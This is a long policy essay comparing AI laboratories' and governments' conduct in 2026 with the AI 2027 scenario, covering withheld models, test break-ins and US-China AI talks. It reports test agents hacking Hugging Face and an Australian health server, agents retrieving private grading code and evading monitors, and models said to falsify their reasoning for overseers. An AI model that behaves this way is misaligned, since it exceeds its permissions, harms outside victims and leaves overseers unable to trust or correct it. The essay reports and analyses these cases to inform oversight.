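Players in an exercise lose nothing by deploying a dangerous system. In 2026, real laboratories faced similar choices while customers and investors waited. METR's measurements suggested that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. No laboratory has said it has anything like the superintelligence in AI 2027, but the events of 2026 offer a first chance to compare real laboratories with those in the scenarios.

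### A model Anthropic would not sell

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was far ahead of the company's previous best model, which was two months old. On the 2026 American mathematical olympiad, for example, the score rose from 42.3 to 97.6 per cent, according to the AI vendor WaveSpeed. Anthropic was worried about the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

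Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

A laboratory may hold a model back out of caution, secrecy or both. Suppose it finds that its new model can break into hospital networks. Keeping the model off the market stops criminals from using it, but also stops rivals from training on its outputs or finding out how good it is. Outsiders can learn something about the motive from what else the laboratory does. A cautious laboratory would warn people about the model and limit its own use of it, while one that mainly wanted an advantage would say nothing and use the model as much as it could.

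On the first count, Anthropic behaved cautiously. It gave the model to Google, one of its main competitors, and published a 244-page account of what the model could do. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never published such a document for a model it was not selling. This is slightly weaker evidence of openness than it seems, because Anthropic could no longer have kept the model's existence secret by the time of the announcement. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that news of the model had leaked by accident on 26 March.

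Anthropic soon released a model of the same class as the restricted Mythos to the public. Fable 5, released on 9 June, had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had recently considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards.

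The first gap was nine weeks and the second was twelve. Nine weeks may have been enough to build good safeguards, or competition may have cut that work short. The AI Futures Project's scenario with several laboratories predicts that competition will lead to early releases, but the dates fit either explanation.

### Models that stay inside the company

By the summer, Anthropic had a stronger model than Mythos 5. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers two unreleased successors, Model 1 and Model 2. Staff heavily used Model 2, the better of the two, to write software and automate engineering work, SC Media reported in *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic had no plan to release it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026).

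At that point, the gap between internal and released models was modest. On an index of general ability that 新智元 quotes from an online commentator, Mythos Preview scored 158.9, Mythos 5 161.3 and Model 2 162.8. On a test drawn from Anthropic's research tasks, Model 2 succeeded 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the company's human researchers. Anthropic said AI had clearly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two.

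A doubling in the pace of progress is one of the conditions that trigger the automated-research threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's October estimate was about that high, though METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic sets the threshold itself and can change it, and its August report lists an updated version among recent policy changes. Brundage has pointed out that the leading laboratories all reserve the right to relax their safeguards if competitors do.

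The law requires little public disclosure about internal models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of AI, but exempts those summaries from public records requests. Anthropic's policy goes further, with a partly redacted public report that covers unreleased models and describes a review held before the company starts using a model internally. In the AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, OpenBrain does not show its internal models to Britain's safety institute.

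### What insiders say

By November, the gap between public and unreleased models may have grown much wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. According to these sources, the models are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models, and some fear that executives will put profit first.

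Part of this account is on the public record. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The claims about deception and loss of control rest only on the account's two dozen sources, who are too few to show how common a view is among thousands of employees.

Far more employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement whose 1,171 signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They do not claim that existing models are too dangerous to release, so the statement supports only the milder half of what Mills reports.

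OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. A delay of several months would be evidence that a leading laboratory will give up speed for safety, though a delay of a few days would show little.

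The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that internal use of a model is more dangerous than public use. If a laboratory does not trust a model with the public, it should trust the model even less to build its successor, because the model could corrupt the successor's training data or leave it a way to escape. Anthropic also judges, in its own risk assessment, that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use.

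Patel expects laboratories to withhold their models from the public more and more. To release a model, a company has to build safety filters and user interfaces, consult lawyers and train the model for work its own researchers do not need. This work takes effort away from automated research, which a company hoping to reach superintelligence first expects to be far more profitable. Patel proposes a rule that nobody may use a model to build a better one until the public has had access to the existing model for 90 days.

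His argument works better for some dangers than for others. A model that would help anyone make a biological weapon is a serious threat if the public can use it, but much less of one if only a few hundred vetted employees can. A model that deceives its overseers is dangerous in either case. The 90-day rule would also regularly show rival governments how capable American systems were, which could calm or alarm them depending on what they saw.

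### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that about 1,200 had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The incident became public the same month.

Other laboratories soon disclosed or confirmed cases of their own. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September in which its models broke into real systems. It had told the models they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and the *Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents. News of an OpenAI breach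 of Australian government servers followed later in September.

In the Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) compares the tests to launching a guided missile that veers off course. He objects to the idea that the software had bad intentions. Anthropic did call its models' behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Under either description, the laboratories had lost track of what their own tests were attacking.

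In the AI 2027 scenario, the public learns about Agent-4's dangerous behaviour from a leaked memo. In 2026, four leading companies acknowledged serious incidents themselves, and the first admission may have made the later ones easier. But staying silent about a break-in would have been risky, because the victim is outside the company and can report it. When a model deceives its own testers, there is no outside victim to report it. OpenAI has described one internal incident, in which agents ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code. But a company can disclose only the incidents it notices, and METR reported in October that agents could evade OpenAI's internal monitoring in several ways.

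### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treated the attack on Hugging Face as a warning to the whole industry. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group of more capable agents could use hijacked computers to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI.

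Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense. Models were then so weak that studying them to make later ones safe would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
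- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments' help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that politics moves slowly, likening political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

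OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. But none of this amounted to a pause. After the employees' statement in July, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that the way forward included "coordinating to slow down future development as needed". The company did not formally pause, however, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

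### How much time a lead can buy

Anthropic has reasons to race as well as to slow down. In May, it published a paper on US-China competition in 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, calls such arguments articles of faith that ignore contrary evidence.

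The September essay keeps the same priority. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because if they slowed by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead and might come to dominate them militarily. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) examines this passage at length.

That rule may not provide the year or two Amodei wants. The AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese companies kept their pace, they would catch up in seven months. Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they would have fewer American advances to copy. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower needs twelve months to close a six-month gap. At that ratio, a seven-month lead would allow about fourteen months of delay, which is near the low end of Amodei's range and would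 use up the entire American lead.

If American laboratories have much stronger unreleased models, their real lead could be longer than seven months, and they could slow down for longer than outsiders realise without losing it. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips, which could help preserve the lead.

Bauschard sees a danger in that approach. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it must act soon, perhaps against Taiwan, or lose its chance. The bargaining theory of war supports this concern. He also questions what counts as a lead, since one country might have the best model while the other makes more drones and uses AI in more factories, and a higher benchmark score does not show which would win a war. He finds it inconsistent to warn that AI may escape human control while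 assuming, when discussing China, that AI will obey the government that owns it.

### Whether companies can restrain themselves

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks commerce comes first. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei wrote his essay, and it did not delay its stock market listing. Karpf mainly criticizes the plan for outside evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Karpf also argues that the evaluators will not be independent if Anthropic's backers pay them what its engineers earn, and that many will eventually apply for jobs at the company if they earn a fifth as much.

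Anthropic removed key evidence from METR's autumn study, which supports part of this criticism. But METR still published an estimate that outsiders could not have obtained on their own. Evaluators without legal powers can therefore inform the public, though they cannot make a company stop.

Amodei does not want to rely on voluntary action alone and outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself. As Patel describes that limit, a laboratory would have to wait 60 to 90 days at first, and perhaps much longer later, before using a new model to help develop a stronger one. The same delay would hold a laboratory back more as progress sped up. If progress were 10 times as fast as in early 2025, a 90-day wait would equal two and a half years of progress at the early 2025 pace. A company that waited alone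 would fall far behind, so the rule would have to bind its competitors too.

Until such a law exists, Amodei relies on a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company spreads to others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and leading others to do the same. Since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can also set an example, Mowshowitz doubts that the added influence of being first justifies speeding up the field.

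### The scenarios' laboratories and the real ones

| What AI 2027 led readers to expect | What happened in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories keep their strongest models for internal use | Anthropic and OpenAI both did | Borne out |
| Only insiders, officials and spies know what those models can do | Anthropic published assessments of Mythos Preview and Model 2 | Contradicted in part |
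| The public learns of dangerous behaviour through a leak | Companies acknowledged the break-ins, but fears about newer models came from unnamed insiders | Contradicted in part |
| Laboratories sideline employees who worry about safety | Over a thousand employees signed a public statement, some of them very senior | No sign of it in public |
| Competition keeps laboratories going after warning signs | Leaders called for a slower pace, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI paused | Borne out so far |
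| The strongest model deceives its developers | Unnamed insiders report false reasoning | Outsiders cannot check |
| China steals the weights of an internal model | A successful theft might stay secret on both sides | Outsiders cannot check |

The fourth row shows the clearest difference in mood. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Biddle reports that Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, publicly agreed and put the odds above 10 per cent. OpenBrain would probably have sidelined both researchers.

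The fifth row is consistent with the Intelligence Rising games, in which companies talked about safety but kept racing. Outsiders cannot easily see what share of their compute real laboratories devote to safety, so it is hard to compare them with OpenBrain, which devotes 3 per cent.

Unless Chinese officials have better information from spies, they have to judge American progress from public material. In August, they could read that Anthropic's best internal model was slightly better than Mythos 5. 新智元's headline compared the model to a secretly held nuclear weapon, although the article described a modest improvement. In November, they could read that two American companies had far more powerful models and doubted their own ability to control them. If Burdette and Demelash are right about which beliefs make a preventive attack more likely, the November account is more dangerous, whether or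 not it is accurate.

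## What governments have done as AI capability rose

The American government set out to win an AI race more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos. In January 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump signed an order that made "global AI dominance" a goal of national policy. In July, the White House published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*. In November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which connects AI to government laboratories' data and supercomputers to speed up science. His order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the leading AI companies stayed private and separate, so the mission was not the merged project Aschenbrenner had predicted.

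### Chips and the armed forces

US policy on selling AI chips to China has changed direction several times. The Biden administration first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In April 2025, the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it relented in July. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The administration tightened its restrictions again just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

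In late 2025, Trump seems to have seen AI chips largely as a product to sell and bargain with. A government that expected a few months' lead in AI to decide the next war would be very unlikely to sell its rival the chips needed to close the gap. The restrictions of November 2026 may reflect more alarm about AI, but they also came days before tariff talks, when both sides had reason to look tough.

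In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military "AI-first", with AI assisting in everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). A memo promised leading American models to three million military and civilian staff, at every level of classification. Officials told CNN that the country must not be behind in AI if it ever had to fight China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

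The US government found it hard to stop using Anthropic's AI after falling out with the company. Hours after Trump declared that federal agencies would stop using it, he launched a major air attack on Iran with the help of the same tools, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). The other side could use American models too. Schuler reports that Anthropic said in September it had stopped a user linked to Iran who had been using Claude to track American warships and compile targeting material.

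### After Mythos and the break-ins

The clearest US response to a rise in AI capability was the block on Fable 5 in June 2026, two months after the announcement of Mythos. The block kept models of that class off the market only until September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1.

The attack on Hugging Face in July led to proposals in Congress but no new federal limits. On 23 July, members of the House unveiled a bill that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a proposal that, according to Biddle, would halt the development of advanced AI. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and in November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company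 should have foreseen the attack.

A kill switch would protect people from a model that escapes its developers' control, unless the model had already copied itself elsewhere. It would have little effect on a race between countries, whereas a ban would have a large one, but an American law can't bind Chinese laboratories.

When asked about regulating advanced AI during Xi's visit in September, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Prosecutors can punish a company after its model has done damage, but they do not test models beforehand. The safety audits in that month's White House accord go a little further than that.

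### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces began planning to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an AI chatbot's mistake. An intelligence report had circulated in the military with the chatbot's false claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the error on its website in September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

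According to Schuler, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then had AI turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the claim look like the result of ordinary analysis. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.

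Officials caught the error when they checked the intelligence behind the report and found that the claim about the cargo came from the chatbot. They called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Its account relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, had not commented when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

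One source's claim that the report had "almost started a war" is probably too strong. In 1993, without using AI, American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the two countries did not come close to war. The 2026 case was more dangerous because American forces were already fighting in the region and preparing to board by force.

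AI may have made such errors more likely by making reports easier to write. Suppose officials catch 95 per cent of false reports before anyone acts on them. If analysts write 20 false reports a year, one gets through. If AI lets them write ten times as many reports of the same quality, ten get through, and probably more, because the same officials have ten times as much to check. CNN found that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no common standard for verifying what the systems produce.

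Biddle thinks the episode counts against people who worry about rogue AI, since this model nearly caused a disaster under direct human supervision. It does show that a model can bring two nuclear powers close to a clash without being superhuman or disobedient. But fear of China adds to both this danger and that of rogue AI. It is partly why the Pentagon hurried AI into use, and it gives laboratories a reason to hurry the development of stronger models.

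A similar mistake about an AI programme would be harder to catch. Officials could trace the claim about the ship to a manifest and some intercepts. A report that a Chinese laboratory had begun an intelligence explosion might rest on chip purchases, staff movements and a few stolen messages, and even a careful reviewer might not be able to rule it out. Proposals such as MAIM would have governments rely on such reports when deciding whether to sabotage a rival's programme.

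### An OpenAI agent on an Australian server

On 23 September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced in New York that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website that many researchers use for statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. When the site blocked the agent's access to some information, the agent found a vulnerability and got into the systems behind the public pages, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

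The agent did little direct harm. OpenAI said the agent had reached only aggregate data and file names, not patients' records (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the information had not been behind "a particularly high fence", but that nobody had asked the agent to climb it. He called the incident the first known case of an AI agent getting into the Australian government's systems without permission.

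ABC News dates the OpenAI agent's hack of the Australian government to 18 July, while The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* puts it in June. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, nearly eight weeks after the first date and more than ten after the second, in an email to a department's general address. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Albanese called the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable, and said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's own security agencies had noticed nothing.

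News of the breach broke on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington, Cory Alpert notes in *US v China* (The Straits Times, 2026). Alpert argues that the breach raised, for the first time, the possibility that AI could commit hostile acts no politician had decided on. The attack on Hugging Face had already raised that possibility, but its victim was a company. A government, unlike a company, has an army and may treat a break-in as an act of another state.

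Australia is an American ally, so nobody there seems to have suspected an attack by Washington. If the agent had got into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese investigators might have traced it to an American company weeks before the company noticed, and they would have had to guess whether the American government was behind it. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players who suspected China of a cyberattack by AI wanted to treat it as an act of war. Chinese officials might reason about America in the same way.

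### Accusations of copying

On 8 September, three American security agencies also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, perhaps to millions of questions, so that it learns to give similar ones. This costs far less than working out independently how to make a model that good, and unlike stealing weights, it does not require a break-in.

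Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors.

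The share of Chinese progress that comes from distillation affects how much an American laboratory could gain by keeping its models to itself. Suppose Chinese laboratories are seven months behind and currently advance as fast as American ones. If half of their progress comes from distillation, a year without new American models to copy would widen the gap to about 13 months. If only a tenth does, the gap would grow to about eight months. An American government that believes its own official's account therefore has a reason to favour secrecy, even though secrecy would leave Beijing less certain about what American laboratories have.

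### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, a month after the announcement of Mythos, Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials saw the talks partly as a way to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. Such information could keep a government from exaggerating the threat from a rival, but a delegation has reason to say little if it knows the other side is there to gather intelligence.

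On 20 September, four days before Xi's White House visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept export controls on chips out of the talks. That made agreement easier, but it meant the talks did not address the main way the United States is trying to slow Chinese AI.

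At the summit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. On 26 September, both governments announced what they had agreed, as reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026):

- They would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.
- They would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI in November.
- They would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

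Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, was less impressed and said there were "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the emphasis on contact between officials and soldiers was meant to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship. Older disputes took up much of the meeting. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that the governments extended their trade truce by only two months and put off decisions on tariffs, rare earths and technology restrictions. They also made no progress on Taiwan, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

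CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In official statements since then, the term does not necessarily mean AI far beyond human ability. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen with great interest, but without going into a definition. Their use of the term is therefore poor evidence that either of them expects an intelligence explosion.

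On 10 November, Bessent said each side would use the dialogue to share its methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither side promised to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. On the same day, Trump spoke against global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military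 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

That rule covers far more decisions than the nuclear agreement of 2024, but people can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Humans were involved throughout the episode with the Chinese ship. An analyst asked the question, other people read the report, and commanders prepared the boarding. The operation stopped because someone checked the evidence, and the rule as Bessent described it does not require that check.

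The incident channel could do more good, because it would let Washington tell Beijing quickly that a break-in was an accident. But it can work only if the American government knows about the break-in. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia, and a hotline between presidents would not have made the company notice any sooner. China would also have to believe the message, and an American government that had ordered an attack would have reason to blame a runaway agent.

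In terms of the bargaining theory of war, these agreements address misunderstanding but do little about the commitment problem. No published term would let either country check how strong the other's AI is, or stop a country that pulled ahead from using its advantage. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three summits and Xi had improved his standing. Others quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new American restrictions on AI chips could strain the détente.

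### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's published plans are mostly about using AI. A 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that China should rely on itself in AI and direct its work towards applications. The August 2025 "AI Plus" policy set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential use by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It has no comparable target for building AGI.

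China's spending also falls short of an all-out race. In January 2025, the state set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Four American companies planned to spend about 80 times as much in 2026 alone. This comparison somewhat understates China's spending, because local governments, state banks and companies also pay for AI, and the state subsidises chipmaking separately.

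Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the state's plans. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. DeepSeek has long said that it aims for AGI. A government can benefit if its companies reach such goals, even if its own plans leave them out.

Specialists explain China's emphasis on AI adoption in different ways. It fits Mueller's suggestion that China may be content to follow, and Mazarr's finding that Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual contest. Chan's testimony supports another explanation, that Chinese laboratories would race if they could but lack chips and capital, so China may emphasize adoption only because of these shortages.

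China's chip policy suggests that its government was preparing for a long contest. When the United States again allowed sales of the H20 chip to China in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing seemed to care more about building up its own chip industry and avoiding hidden flaws in American hardware. However, the H20 was a weak chip, and China made this decision almost a year before Mythos.

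China's record on secrecy is mixed. In early 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets. Yet Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which anyone can download and test. A country hiding a crash programme would probably not publish its strongest models, but it could release good ones while keeping better ones back, as American companies do.

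On this evidence, Rendall and colleagues were probably right that China is not yet determined to reach superintelligence first. Its companies compete hard with the chips they have, while the state focuses on adoption and self-sufficiency. CNAS looks at how either country might gain or lose power and influence as AGI arrives, not only at who builds it first. A country that came second but used AI in more of its factories might do well in a slow transition. That strategy would help much less if the leader's AI improved too fast for anyone to copy.

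China's policy could also change quickly. China published the 2017 plan two months after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Officials had started drafting it before the match, but many Chinese officials and researchers took AlphaGo's victories as a warning. A public American breakthrough could have a similar effect, and China's government now has far more money and expertise to put into AI.

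### What rising capability caused

A jump in AI capability probably caused a government action if the action came soon after a specific advance, responded to something models had only just become able to do, and departed from earlier policy. By that test, most of what the two governments did in 2025 and 2026 had older causes.

| Act | More likely cause | Why |
|---|---|---|
| American controls on chip exports | Older rivalry | They began in 2022, and Trump loosened and tightened them during trade disputes |
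| The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy | Both | It came before Mythos, but officials feared falling behind China in AI |
| The block on Fable 5 | Rising capability | It came two months after Mythos and singled out a model of the same class |
| Proposals in Congress for a kill switch and a ban | Rising capability | They followed the attack on Hugging Face |
| The accusations of distillation | Both | American complaints about Chinese copying are decades old, but stronger models offer more to copy |
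| The preparations to board the Chinese ship | Older rivalry and hasty adoption | A war was under way, and the chatbot's error required no great ability |
| The channel for reporting AI incidents | Rising capability | The United States proposed it two months after the attack on Hugging Face |

The acts in the table that rising capability probably caused are attempts to control AI or discuss it, and none is an attempt to hurt China. This record is better than many of the scenarios and games would suggest, but that may only mean that the jump has been small so far. Both governments could see that the best models were improving fast, but neither had to believe that it was about to become helpless.

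Restraint has also required little sacrifice. Sharing test methods does not set either country back in the race, whereas a pause or an end to export controls might. The Shenzhen meeting took place five days before Axios reported that American laboratories held models far more powerful than their public ones, so it does not show how Beijing would respond to such news.

None of these acts was an attack by the United States or China on the other's AI programme. Iran's bombing of data centres in March came closest, but it was part of a war fought over other issues. Secret sabotage may have taken place without being detected, or the victim may have chosen not to disclose it.
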